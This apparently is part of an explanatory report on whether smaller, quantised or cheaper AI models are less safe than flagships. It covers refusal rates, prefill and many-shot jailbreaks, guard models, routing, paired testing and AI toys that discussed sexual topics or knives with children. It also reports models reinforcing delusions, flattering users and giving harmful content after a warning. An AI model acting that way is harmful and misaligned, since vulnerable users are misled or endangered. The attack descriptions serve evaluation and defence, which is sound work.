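Kadadekar tested six models of up to 7B parameters in different number formats, for a total of 51 combinations. The most worrying results came from AWQ and GPTQ, two common ways to make 4-bit copies. In seven of the 11 copies made with these methods, the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points, while a standard measure of answer quality held steady or improved. The table shows the change in refusal rate for three of the models.

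| Model | AWQ copy | GPTQ copy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −61.8 points | −68.2 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −22.7 points | −20.9 points |
| Mistral-7B | −15.9 points | −12.3 points |

Smaller models may be more fragile, since the 1B Llama lost about three times as much as the 3B one from the same release. One pair of models isn't enough to establish this, but Kaya cites a 2026 study by Park and colleagues in which failures at 2 bits were concentrated in the smallest models. The quantization method also matters a lot. Q4_K_M, a milder 4-bit format, never changed the refusal rate by more than 2.7 points, as counted by the main judge.

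Rounding can also make a model more cautious. Kaya compared three models of 3B to 4B parameters with their 4-bit copies. The copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of a set of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0% for the original, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style. In a different test, Kaya had each model continue from the first few words of a compliant reply, taken from a version of the same model altered to stop it refusing. The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

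To find out why, Kaya made more copies with errors of the same overall size in a shuffled or random pattern. The effects of these errors averaged close to zero. Reversing the real rounding errors reversed the estimated effect, and doubling or halving them changed behaviour roughly in proportion. The damage therefore depends on which parameters the rounding changes and in which direction, so the number of bits alone doesn't predict it.

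Even 8-bit copies, whose overall rates stayed the same, gave replies that were graded differently from the original model's on 3% to 10% of prompts. Finding a few newly unsafe replies in a compressed model therefore doesn't show that compression made it less safe, because other replies may have become safer.

Differences between models can also be larger than the effect of quantisation. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), five uncompressed models refused between 10.2% and 74.9% of harmful medical requests, a larger spread than any change quantisation caused. Providers can quantise flagship models too, so quantisation explains a gap between two versions only if the provider quantises the smaller one more coarsely or quantisation harms the smaller one more.

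Pruning can do harm in a more obvious way, by removing parts of the network that refusals depend on. Pal reports that Chhabra and Khalili found that quantisation usually keeps refusal closer to the original than pruning does. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) presents a pruning method that spares those parts. Models pruned this way refused up to 50% more often than models pruned normally to use the same amount of computation. Pruning can also be used to improve safety. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), researchers removed the parts linked to unsafe replies, and the refusal rate on one set of prompts rose from 55.7% to 93.2%.

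### Two explanations that nobody has measured

Customers choose cheap models partly for speed, so smaller versions may do less reasoning before they answer. More reasoning can help, as it did for Muse Spark in SAFE-Teen. Howe and colleagues cite work by Zaremba and colleagues suggesting that models are more robust when they use more computation to answer. But Giskard found that reasoning models were not significantly safer overall. Nobody has compared a flagship with its smaller version at a series of matched reasoning settings, so how much of the gap comes from reasoning is unknown. A company with access to both versions could run that test.

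Developers may also put less safety work into their cheap models. They don't publish how many safety examples each version gets or how many people work on it, so this too is conjecture. The public evidence concerns testing and filters, such as the classifier that OpenAI listed for GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra but not for Luna. The safety gap varies between developers and changes between updates, as it should if neglect were the main cause, but differences in training data or chance could have the same effect. GPT-5-nano's good replies to people in crisis show that a developer can train a very small version to handle at least some dangers well.

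### Why a weaker model can be the safer one

A smaller model can also be less harmful, because it may comply with a harmful request but produce nothing that anyone could use. For example, if a small model complied with 60 of 100 harmful requests and gave usable help in one-fifth of those cases, it would give 12 usable answers. If a large model complied with only 30 but gave usable help in four-fifths of those cases, it would give 24.

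This protection disappears quickly as models get larger. In Pal's test, muddled replies were common in the 0.5B Qwen model but made up only 12.3% of the 7B model's replies to disguised requests and 1.4% of the 72B model's. A commercial mini version writes fluently, so its customers can't rely on muddled replies for protection.

Greater skill also makes a model vulnerable to new attacks. One method fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant answering harmful questions, so that the model continues the pattern. Howe and colleagues note that such attacks often work better on larger models, which learn more from examples and can read longer prompts. The encoding jailbreak in Giskard's tests also depends on the target model's skill. The 27B Gemma model that gave an ethical warning and then the full harmful answer may be another case where skill made compliance worse.

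A smaller version's limited ability makes it safer only when the harm requires skill, as writing working malware does. The phone company's customer could be harmed by a polite one-line confirmation that their account will close on Friday, which almost any model can write. In such cases, the smaller version is worse at inference but no less useful to a criminal.

### Which gaps training could close

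More safety training would be the right remedy for some of these causes and a waste of effort for others.

| Cause | What would probably close the gap |
|---|---|
| The model learns less from each safety example | More examples for the smaller version |
| Distillation or later training wears away caution | Safety training as the last step, with better-chosen data |
| The developer neglects the cheaper version | The same safety work that the flagship gets |
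| Rounding errors weaken refusals | A different number format, checked against the original |
| The model reasons too little before answering | A higher reasoning setting, at a higher price |
| The model can't infer an unstated danger | Training for familiar situations, and possibly only a more capable model for new ones |

The last cause, and the hardest to fix, is that small models seem to apply safety training less well to dangers it didn't cover. Fine-tuning brought the 1B model in the emotional-safety study level with the 70B model on average, but it remained 14 points behind on suicide and self-harm. In Howe and colleagues' experiments, small models could learn to resist the attack they were trained against, but they adapted less well when the attack changed. Both results suggest that after a small model is trained on known dangers, tests of those dangers will overstate how safely it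 handles unfamiliar ones.

A developer could check this by training a smaller version until it matched its flagship on a set of known crisis conversations, then testing both models on conversations of a kind neither had seen. If the smaller version kept up, its earlier weakness came from training, but if it fell behind again, that would be evidence of a limit on what it can infer. The new conversations would need to spread their hints over many messages, since GPT-5-nano has already done well when all the hints were in a single message.

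## What is at stake when a company switches to a cheaper model

A company choosing a model often can't find out whether the smaller version is less safe, let alone why. The price is much easier to look up. In late September 2026, OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, then its flagship. GPT-6 Sol cost a fifth as much and GPT-6 Luna a hundredth.

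### What the phone company would save

Suppose the phone company's chatbot handles a million conversations a month. Each one starts with 1,000 tokens of company instructions. The customer then sends five messages of 50 tokens and gets five replies of 200. The company pays for the instructions and the whole conversation so far each time the model replies, so the five replies use 7,750 tokens of input, or about 8,000, and 1,000 tokens of output. With prices per million tokens, the monthly bill is:

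bill = 8,000 × input price + 1,000 × output price

The table applies this to three OpenAI lines. The prices for the two older ones come from OpenAI's *Pricing* page.

| Model | Input price | Output price | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $50.00 | $130,000 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | $26,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $1,300 |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | $15.00 | $35,000 |
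| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.75 | $4.50 | $10,500 |
| GPT-5 | $1.25 | $10.00 | $20,000 |
| GPT-5-mini | $0.25 | $2.00 | $4,000 |

Moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.4 mini would save the phone company $24,500 a month. Moving from Astra to Luna would save $128,700 a month, or about $1.5 million a year. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November at $8 and $40, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026). At those prices, the model would cost the company $104,000 a month, still 80 times as much as Luna.

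Discounts don't narrow the price gap between the GPT-6 models. For all three, OpenAI charges a tenth of the usual input price for repeated text that it has stored, such as the company's instructions. OpenAI tells its business customers that more reasoning doesn't raise the price per token, but it can use more tokens. If Luna produced five times as much output, the bill for Luna would be $3,300.

A business with 10,000 conversations a month would save less than $1,300 by moving from Astra to Luna, so it might not switch. Companies with the most customers have the strongest incentive to switch, and a small rise in their failure rate would affect the most people.

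### How customers end up on a smaller model

Sometimes a manager decides to switch, and model developers encourage it. When OpenAI cut the prices of GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna in July 2026, it suggested that companies could now afford to run jobs such as classifying customer interactions on a large scale. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) gives routine extraction and summarization as suggested work for Luna. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work. This advice sorts jobs by how much skill they need, and nearly all customer service is everyday work.

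A company may choose a cheaper model for its performance as well as its price. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs less to run than Claude Fable 5 and is better at many tasks.

A company can also use routing, where software chooses a model for each request. A router that sorts requests by difficulty would send easy ones to the smaller model and hard ones to the flagship, but a dangerous request can look easy. The suicidal customer's request to close a phone line on Friday and move the leftover credit involves two simple steps, so a router that read only the latest message would probably send it to the cheapest model.

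Anthropic has routed requests by risk, for a different purpose. Finout, a company that helps businesses track cloud costs, describes how this worked for Claude Fable 5. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and Anthropic told users when it did. Opus 4.8 cost half as much as Fable 5, so some of the riskiest requests went to the cheaper model. That makes sense for hacking, but not for a customer in crisis, who needs the model that is better at noticing what they haven't said.

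Usage limits, like those ChatGPT has had, can move people to a smaller model partway through a conversation. The people who write the most reach a limit first, and someone who has been talking to a chatbot all night about a delusion is likely to be among them. The smaller model then continues a long conversation that may already have gone wrong.

Free users often have no choice of model. In July 2026, people on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans could use the mid-priced Terra in two of OpenAI's work products, while people on more expensive plans could choose between models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists plans from Pro to Enterprise as including the new flagship, but not the free plan. Paying users don't always get the flagship either. In OpenAI's October price list for large organisations, the ChatGPT option called "GPT-6" ran on Sol, and only "GPT-6 Pro" used Astra. An employee who picked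 "GPT-6" could easily assume it was the best GPT-6 model.

When a provider retires a model, even companies that were happy with it have to choose a replacement. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, and will keep customers' fine-tuned models running only until it retires the models they are based on. A company that had fine-tuned GPT-4o to respond carefully to distressed customers would lose that work when OpenAI retires GPT-4o. GPT-4o costs $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and the closest GPT-6 model in price is Sol, at $2 and $10. A company that kept the same budget would therefore move from a former flagship to a mid-priced model. It might still get a safer chatbot, because Transluce found that the newest models reinforce delusions far less often than GPT-4o did.

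Finally, a company that buys through a reseller has to trust that it is getting the model it pays for. A reseller could increase its profit by quietly serving a smaller model or a more heavily quantised copy. Eight providers sold GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. The ModelIndex page comparing them has a quantisation column, but it was blank for OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft. A buyer therefore can't use the page to rule out substitution, though a blank isn't evidence of it. Buyers of finished products may know even less, since reporters disagreed about which model one talking teddy bear used.

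### Why ordinary quality checks miss the difference

A careful company would test the smaller model before switching, probably on a random sample of past conversations. Suppose 2% of the phone company's conversations are sensitive, meaning a bad reply could do serious harm, and the flagship fails 22% of these and the smaller model 35%. A sample of 500 conversations would contain about ten sensitive ones, of which the flagship would fail about two and the smaller model three or four.

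That result would not support a conclusion. If each model's failures were independent, the smaller model would match or beat the flagship in about a third of such tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the company would need about 190 sensitive conversations per model. A random sample would need about 9,500 conversations to include that many.

An average score can even point the wrong way. Suppose the smaller model is slightly better at routine questions, failing 4.5% of them compared with the flagship's 5%. The flagship's overall failure rate is:

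0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 22% = 5.3%

The smaller model's is:

0.98 × 4.5% + 0.02 × 35% = 5.1%

The company would see a cheaper model with a better score and switch, though its most vulnerable customers would be worse off.

Under some common measures of service, the worst failures would count as successes. If the chatbot confirms that the customer's line will close on Friday, it has done what the customer asked in a short conversation with no complaint. If it stopped to ask whether the customer was all right, the conversation would take longer and might get a low rating.

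Short tests can also miss failures that appear later in a conversation. In November 2026, the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, published tests of seven AI toys. According to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), the filters in the two worst toys became less reliable as conversations went on. A tester who asked only a few questions could have passed both toys.

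### How many extra failures a switch could cause

The number of extra failures depends on how many conversations there are, how many of them are sensitive, and how far apart the two models are:

extra failures = conversations × sensitive share × (small model's failure rate − large model's failure rate)

With the figures used so far, the increase is 1,000,000 × 0.02 × (0.35 − 0.22), or 2,600 high-risk replies a month, counting one per failed conversation. These inputs are illustrative. The 2% is invented, and the failure rates are roughly the middle of the ranges for GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 in the donated health conversations, where the two models answered different questions. Not every high-risk reply leads to harm.

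Switching from GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini would save $16,000 a month, or $6.15 for each extra failure. The table shows how that second figure changes with the inputs, keeping GPT-5's failure rate at 22%.

| Sensitive share | Small model's failure rate | Extra failures a month | Saving per extra failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35% | 2,600 | $6.15 |
| 2% | 28% | 1,200 | $13.33 |
| 0.2% | 35% | 260 | $61.54 |
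| 2% | 22% | 0 | No extra failures to divide by |
| 2% | 17% | 1,000 fewer | The switch saves money and prevents failures |

The last two rows are realistic. In OpenAI's simulated conversations about self-harm, GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well as Sol, and in DelusionEval GPT-5.4 Mini endorsed delusions less often than GPT-5.4. A newer small model may also catch up with an older flagship. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Luna at higher reasoning settings matched GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations where users had flagged factual mistakes, for about a hundredth of the cost. That test measured accuracy, so it doesn't show that the two are equally safe.

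At a saving of $6.15 per extra failure, the switch is worthwhile only if the average high-risk reply does less than $6.15 of harm, including harm to customers for which the company isn't legally responsible. Suppose each harmful reply would cost $100,000 to put right and the rest do no harm. The switch would then not be worthwhile if more than about one in 16,000 high-risk replies were harmful. Nobody has measured the real proportion, which may well be lower for wrong advice about vitamins and higher for replies to people who are suicidal.

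A large price gap can make the same damage look more acceptable. If the 13-point difference also applied to GPT-6 Astra and Luna, which nobody has shown, the saving per extra failure would rise to $49.50, but the same 2,600 customers would get high-risk replies.

With a router, the number of extra failures depends on the share of sensitive conversations that it sends to the smaller model. Suppose the company routes 80% of all its conversations to GPT-5-mini and saves $12,800. If the router doesn't account for danger, it also sends 80% of the sensitive conversations there, which adds 2,080 failures. If it classifies messages with quiet hints of danger as easy requests and sends 95% of the sensitive conversations there, it adds 2,470. If it sends only 10%, it adds 260. Keeping GPT-5 for all 20,000 sensitive conversations would cost only $320 a month more than using GPT-5-mini for them, but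 recognising those conversations is difficult.

Lower prices may also lead a company to use its chatbot for more things. At Luna's prices, ten million conversations a month would cost $13,000, a tenth of what one million cost with Astra. If 2% were sensitive and both models failed 22% of those, high-risk replies would rise from 4,400 to 44,000 a month, even though the cheaper model was just as safe. Whether that is a loss depends on how many of the extra customers would otherwise have reached a trained person and how many would have given up in a queue.

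### AI toys and the models inside them

Talking toys provide some real cases, because consumer groups have tested them and reporters have named the models a few of them use. In November 2025, PIRG reported that Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, had discussed sexual topics in detail and explained how to find and light matches. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) reported that OpenAI responded by suspending FoloToy for breaking its policies. FoloToy temporarily stopped selling its AI toys.

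It isn't clear whether the bear, Kumma, was using a small model. Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities* reports that it ran on GPT-4o, then a full-size model. Futurism's *Toys With Emotions* reports that Kumma ran on the smaller GPT-4o mini when it was tested, and that a second toy, the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, runs on it too. The bunny, which Alilo sells for children aged three and up, also discussed sexual topics with testers.

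Even if both toys used the mini version, the tests didn't show that its size was the cause. PIRG tested finished toys, each with its own instructions and filters, and didn't put GPT-4o into the same toy for comparison. R.J. Cross, who led the research, says the problem is that the models in these toys were designed for adults and that AI companies leave it to unvetted toymakers to make them safe. A flagship model designed for adults could also be unsafe for a three-year-old.

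The 2026 tests fit that explanation. Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. The Alilo bunny failed for the second year running, even though the company had promised a rigorous review. The other toy that failed, the $120 GoLabs AI Panda, gave testers a ten-point list of places to look for knives. FoloToy may have changed the model, the instructions or the filters, so Kumma's improvement doesn't show which change mattered.

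Other AI toys raised similar concerns. Common Sense Media (2026) found that 27% of the AI toy outputs it tested were unsuitable for children, though every toy had some protection around sensitive topics. *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* (Mortimer, 2026) reported that at least 28 AI toys were on sale in the UK with no evidence of safety testing. In late November, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales. By early December, Amazon was removing many AI toys and introducing strict safety checks, according to *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (Ulanoff, 2026).

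Flagship models have also caused harm. GPT-4o wrote most of the chatbot messages in the harmful chat histories behind DelusionEval. We can't tell from those histories or the toy tests which size is more dangerous, because more people may have used one size than the other and nobody ran both in the same conversations.

### The case for small models

Cost is also a reason to want small models to succeed. A charity with $2,000 a month to spend on a chatbot could pay for about 15,000 conversations with GPT-6 Astra or 1.5 million with Luna, on the same assumptions as before. Without a small model, most of the people it could reach with Luna would have no chatbot at all. The small model still might not be worth using, because a confident wrong answer about chest pain can be worse than no answer. But the charity should compare Luna with the help those people can get now, which may be very little.

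Smaller models also tend to have less expert knowledge that could be used to cause harm. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern across Meta's Llama 3 models.

Some small models can run on a phone or another device without sending anything to a server. Shi and colleagues list privacy and lower computing needs among their advantages. A person with a question about an abusive partner or a sexually transmitted infection might not ask it at all if a company could read it. Privacy also matters for toys. PIRG found that two of the toys it tested in 2026 listened to nearby conversations whenever they were switched on, and one took photos of a researcher unexpectedly. A toy that runs its own model wouldn't need to send a child's words to a server to reply, though its maker could still choose to collect them.

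The phone company wouldn't get this benefit from GPT-5.4 mini, which runs on OpenAI's servers like the flagship. Running a model on the device also removes some protection. Shi and colleagues say that some of the stronger defences against jailbreaks need extra components or extra reasoning, which a small device may not have room or time for. A product that misbehaves is also harder to stop. OpenAI could cut off Kumma's maker because the bear relied on OpenAI's service, but a developer can't cut off a model that a toymaker has already downloaded and installed.

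## Checks and safeguards for a cheaper model

Before it switches, the phone company can test both models itself. It can give them the same sensitive conversations, under the instructions and filters its chatbot will use, and count how often each one fails. If the smaller model does worse, several safeguards could narrow the gap.

### A paired test before the switch

The test conversations need to last several turns. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) had a simulated user press eight models for agreement over five messages, and 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the first reply.

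The company can replay fixed conversations or use a simulated user who reacts to each reply. With a simulated user, the two models soon face different conversations. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges this weakness in its own experiment. Replaying the same history to both models, as DelusionEval did, gives a fairer comparison. But a replay misses failures that build on a model's own earlier mistakes, so the company should also run a smaller set of live simulations.

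Each dangerous test conversation should have a harmless version, to catch a model that treats every customer as suicidal. If the dangerous conversation has a suicidal customer asking to close their line, the harmless version could have a customer who makes the same requests because they are moving abroad. A model fails the dangerous conversation if it just closes the line, and the harmless one if it offers a crisis number.

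An LLM judge can grade the replies, but people need to check its grades for both models, because its mistakes can make one model look less safe than the other. Suppose both models fail in 20% of the conversations, and the judge wrongly marks 2% of the flagship's good replies and 8% of the smaller model's as failures. Those errors add 1.6 percentage points to the flagship's measured failure rate and 6.4 to the smaller model's, so the smaller model looks 4.8 points worse although the two are equally safe.

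Checkers should see equal numbers of replies from each model, without knowing which model wrote them, and should look at replies the judge passed as well as those it failed. Two checkers are better than one, because graders can disagree. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians who graded replies about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

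### How many conversations the test needs

Suppose the flagship fails 20% of sensitive conversations and the company wants to know if the smaller model fails 25%. With different conversations for each model, it would need about 1,100 per model, as the randomized experiment would. Using the same ones for both usually reduces the number, because only the conversations on which the models disagree show which is safer. For an 80% chance of detecting the rise, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number is roughly:

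conversations needed = 7.85 × share on which the models disagree ÷ (rise in failure rate)²

If the smaller model alone fails 10% of the conversations and the flagship alone fails another 5%, their results differ on 15%. The company then needs 7.85 × 0.15 ÷ 0.05², or about 470 conversations.

| Conversations on which the models disagree | Conversations needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 310 |
| 15% | 470 |
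| 25% | 790 |
| 35% (the models' failures are unrelated) | 1,100 |

A pilot of 100 conversations would give the company a rough idea of which row applies.

Afterwards, the company can compare the two models using McNemar's test, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) used to compare safety filters. The company counts the prompts that only the smaller model failed and those that only the flagship failed, then squares the difference between the counts and divides by their sum. If the counts are 47 and 23, the result is (47 − 23)² ÷ 70, or 8.2. If the models were equally safe, the result would exceed 3.84 by chance only about 5% of the time.

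A lower result wouldn't show that the smaller model is just as safe. If both models failed equally often across 470 conversations but had different results on 15% of them, the margin of error on the difference in failure rates would still be about 3.5 points. The company should therefore decide in advance how large a rise in the failure rate it would accept. It should also run each conversation several times, since Pulipaka and colleagues found that sycophancy rates changed by 3 to 5 points just from repeating a test.

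Running 470 conversations five times each on both GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini would cost only about $56 at the prices used for the phone company's bills. But having two clinicians each spend five minutes on each of 200 replies would take about 33 hours in total, or $3,300 at an assumed $100 an hour. That is about a fifth of the $16,000 the phone company would save each month by moving from GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini. Writing the conversations would add to the cost.

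A business with a hundredth of the customers would save only $160 a month and need almost two years to recover the cost. It could start with the 500 scenarios, simulated user and judge that Pulipaka and colleagues published, although these test for sycophancy, not missed hints of suicide.

### What a better system prompt can do

The easiest safeguard to add is a few more sentences in the system prompt. Pulipaka and colleagues compared a basic prompt with a factual one that told the models to put accuracy first. They scored each conversation for sycophancy and, separately, for coldness, which meant ignoring, distorting or overriding what the user had shared. For example, if a customer insists that the company overcharged them on purpose and mentions that they cried when the bill arrived, a sycophantic reply agrees that the overcharge was deliberate, and a cold one explains the charge without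 acknowledging the crying.

The table shows how often two of the models failed. The researchers wrote the balanced prompt later, to be as firm as the factual one while acknowledging the user's feelings.

| System prompt | Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash, cold | GPT-6 Astra, sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra, cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Factual | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
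| Balanced | 24.9% | 1.8% or less | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

The factual prompt made all eight models less sycophantic but also colder, though the increase in coldness was statistically clear for only five. A company that measured only sycophancy would have missed the coldness. The balanced prompt avoided this problem in all four models tested with it, but Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned it by hand against their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

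Gemini 3.8 Flash with the balanced prompt was about as sycophantic as GPT-6 Astra with the basic prompt. The balanced prompt improved Astra too, so a gap remained between them, though it shrank from 37 points to 17. The two models come from different developers, and nobody has run this comparison on a flagship and its own smaller version.

An extra 500 tokens of instructions would add about $625 to the phone company's monthly bill for GPT-5-mini. That is 4% of what the company saves by switching, so almost any improvement would be worth the cost. But extra instructions do little for dangers the model has to detect on its own, as SAFE-Teen found with its teen-aware prompt.

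### Asking the model to assess the user first

A company could instead have the model assess the user in a separate step before it replies. Aquilina and colleagues tried this in 16-turn conversations with simulated users who grew more distressed. They created two versions of each user, one with a delusion and one without, so they could see what the delusion changed.

Asking four open models to assess the user's distress multiplied the odds of a worse harm score by 0.36 when the user had no delusion. When the user had a delusion, this odds ratio was 2.69 times as high, or about 0.97. On this measure, the benefit almost disappeared but the approach did not make replies more harmful, although the paper's abstract describes it as backfiring under delusional framing.

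During the most dangerous part of the conversation, the models rated deluded users' distress as at least moderate in 88% to 99% of turns, but often failed to act on it. They were less likely to confirm a delusion when they first assessed whether the user was deluded and then wrote themselves a recommendation for how to reply. This method depends on recognising delusions. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the deluded messages, and Llama-3.1-8B labelled 62% of the messages that contained only distress as deluded.

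The extra step would cost the phone company about $3,000 a month with GPT-5-mini, assuming 100 tokens of notes before each reply, which leaves $13,000 of the saving. It would also make customers wait longer. Some small models may not need it. Without any help, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed delusions in fewer than 5% of its replies to deluded users, compared with 41% for the 70B Llama model. Early checks suggested the extra step changed little for Haiku because it was already doing well.

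### Guard models

A guard model is a separate model that screens messages, replies or both for harmful content. In 2025, Young tested ten of them on 935 harmful prompts and 510 harmless ones. In two model families, the smaller guard had higher overall accuracy than the larger one.

| Guard model | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts let through | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 57.6% | 64.1% | 59.9% |
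| Llama Guard 3 8B | 21.8% | 97.3% | 48.4% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 44.9% | 94.3% | 62.4% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 32.2% | 95.9% | 54.7% |

Young suggests that smaller guards may be less prone to memorising their training data. Llama Guard's result has a simpler explanation, which is that the 1B version blocked over a third of the harmless prompts, but this lowered its score only a little because almost two-thirds of the test prompts were harmful. If only 2% of messages were harmful, its accuracy would be about 64% and the 8B version's about 96%. Even then, accuracy would be a poor measure, since a guard that let everything through would score 98%. ShieldGemma's result is more convincing, because the 2B version caught far more harmful prompts and raised only slightly more false alarms.

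One of the models that *Safety-Flag* compares as guards flagged 85% of harmless content, and another missed 54% of harmful content. A company therefore needs to know both error rates for any guard it considers.

Young also wrote 145 new prompts, many of which hid a harmful aim behind a business or research purpose. The most accurate guard, Qwen3Guard-8B, scored 91.0% on published prompts and 33.8% on the new ones. Part of the drop comes from the mix of prompts, because only ten of the new ones were harmless, compared with 500 of the 1,300 published ones. The mix explains all of Llama Guard 3 8B's 26-point drop, since the paper's counts imply that it caught roughly a fifth to a quarter of the harmful prompts in both sets. Qwen3Guard did catch a smaller share of the new harmful prompts, only about a third by the same calculation, compared with about 90% of the published ones.

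Some of the new prompts are debatable, though. One is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering. A security trainer might well ask that, and a phone company wouldn't want its guard to block everyone who did.

Hints spread over several messages are even harder for guards to catch. *AgentHazard* (2026) split harmful computer tasks into steps that each looked innocent. No guard flagged more than 5% of the first steps, and the best flagged 27% of the tasks after seeing every step. The 0.6B, 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3Guard all flagged between 15% and 17% of the complete tasks, so a larger guard wouldn't have helped much. These tasks came from a simulated attacker, not a person in distress, but the phone company's customer also reveals the danger a little at a time.

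Training for the job seems to matter more than a guard's size. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the two guards applied several policies to each text, and a result counted only if every label was right. The 120B guard got every label right 46.3% of the time and the 20B guard 43.6%, while the general-purpose models they were built from scored about 32%. The fine-tuned 1B model in the emotional-safety study also suggests that a small model can learn to spot familiar dangers.

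The best published figures for self-harm come from *Iris Content Guard* (2026). With false alarms limited to 5% of harmless items, its guard flagged 75.3% of the requests about self-harm and 93.2% of the harmful replies. The next best model flagged 68.8% and 51.4%. The test had fewer than 100 items of each kind, so these rates could be off by several percentage points. Screening replies would also miss a polite confirmation that the line will close on Friday.

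A guard that cost as much per token as GPT-6 Luna and read the conversation before each reply would add about $300 to the phone company's monthly bill. It may also slow the chatbot down. OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose which content goes to its own slower guard, and it sometimes shows the reply before the guard has finished. Showing the reply first would suit the phone company, because the customer's line stays open until Friday and even an hour-long check would finish in time.

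### Sending sensitive conversations to a stronger model

A guard can also choose which model answers. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system chose a model separately for each message and that the switch was temporary (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that many paying users were furious because they wanted to stay with the model they had chosen.

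OpenAI soon relied less on the slower models. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes sending these conversations to the faster GPT-5 Instant unless the user had selected a reasoning model. In December 2025, OpenAI removed the router for Free and Go users, which also ended their safety routing. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, OpenAI justified this by citing better safety scores for GPT-5.2 Instant. Gizmodo's *OpenAI defaults free users to cheapest model to cut back on costs* called the change a cost-saving measure, which is compatible with OpenAI's explanation.

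OpenAI has not published a separate figure for the effect of routing. It estimated that replies fell short of its standards 65% to 80% less often after its October 2025 update, but it had also retrained the default model. Retraining alone made a large difference in its tests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5 Instant's score on conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania rose from 27.3% in August to 92.6% in October. OpenAI had built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, so a low August score was expected. Even so, the gain over two months was large, and GPT-5 Instant is still a fast model rather than a flagship.

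Routing by danger would cost the phone company little. Suppose that 20,000 of its million monthly conversations are sensitive, as assumed earlier, and that a guard catches 75% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would send 64,000 conversations to GPT-5, of which only 15,000 would be sensitive. Using GPT-5 for those 64,000 would cost an extra $1,024. Adding the cost of the guard brings the total to about $1,300, which leaves more than 90% of the $16,000 saving.

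Under the same assumptions, the extra failures caused by the switch would fall from 2,600 a month to 650. The second figure is probably too low, because a guard is likely to miss the conversations with the subtlest hints, and a smaller model may also fail those more often.

Having people review the 64,000 flagged conversations at $5 each, however, would cost $320,000 a month, 20 times what the company saves. If sensitive conversations were rarer, nearly all of that money would go on false alarms. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If 0.1% of the phone company's conversations were sensitive, the guard would raise about 67 false alarms for each sensitive conversation it caught. It would cost less to have the stronger model read the flagged conversations first and pass only the worrying ones to staff.

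The company shouldn't copy the message-by-message switching, because it could return the customer to the cheap model just as they ask to close the line. Once a conversation looks sensitive, it should stay with the stronger model, which also has to be the one that did better in the paired test.

Warning signs can also be spread across several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes on earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious concern. Across multiple conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe replies rose by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others, though OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates. The phone company could keep similar notes for its own chatbot at little cost, but it would then have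 to protect sensitive health information about its customers.

### Who answers for a failure

Steel and colleagues point out that every app inherits the baseline safety of the model it runs on. The company that runs the app may also be held responsible for what the app tells customers, as Air Canada was in 2024.

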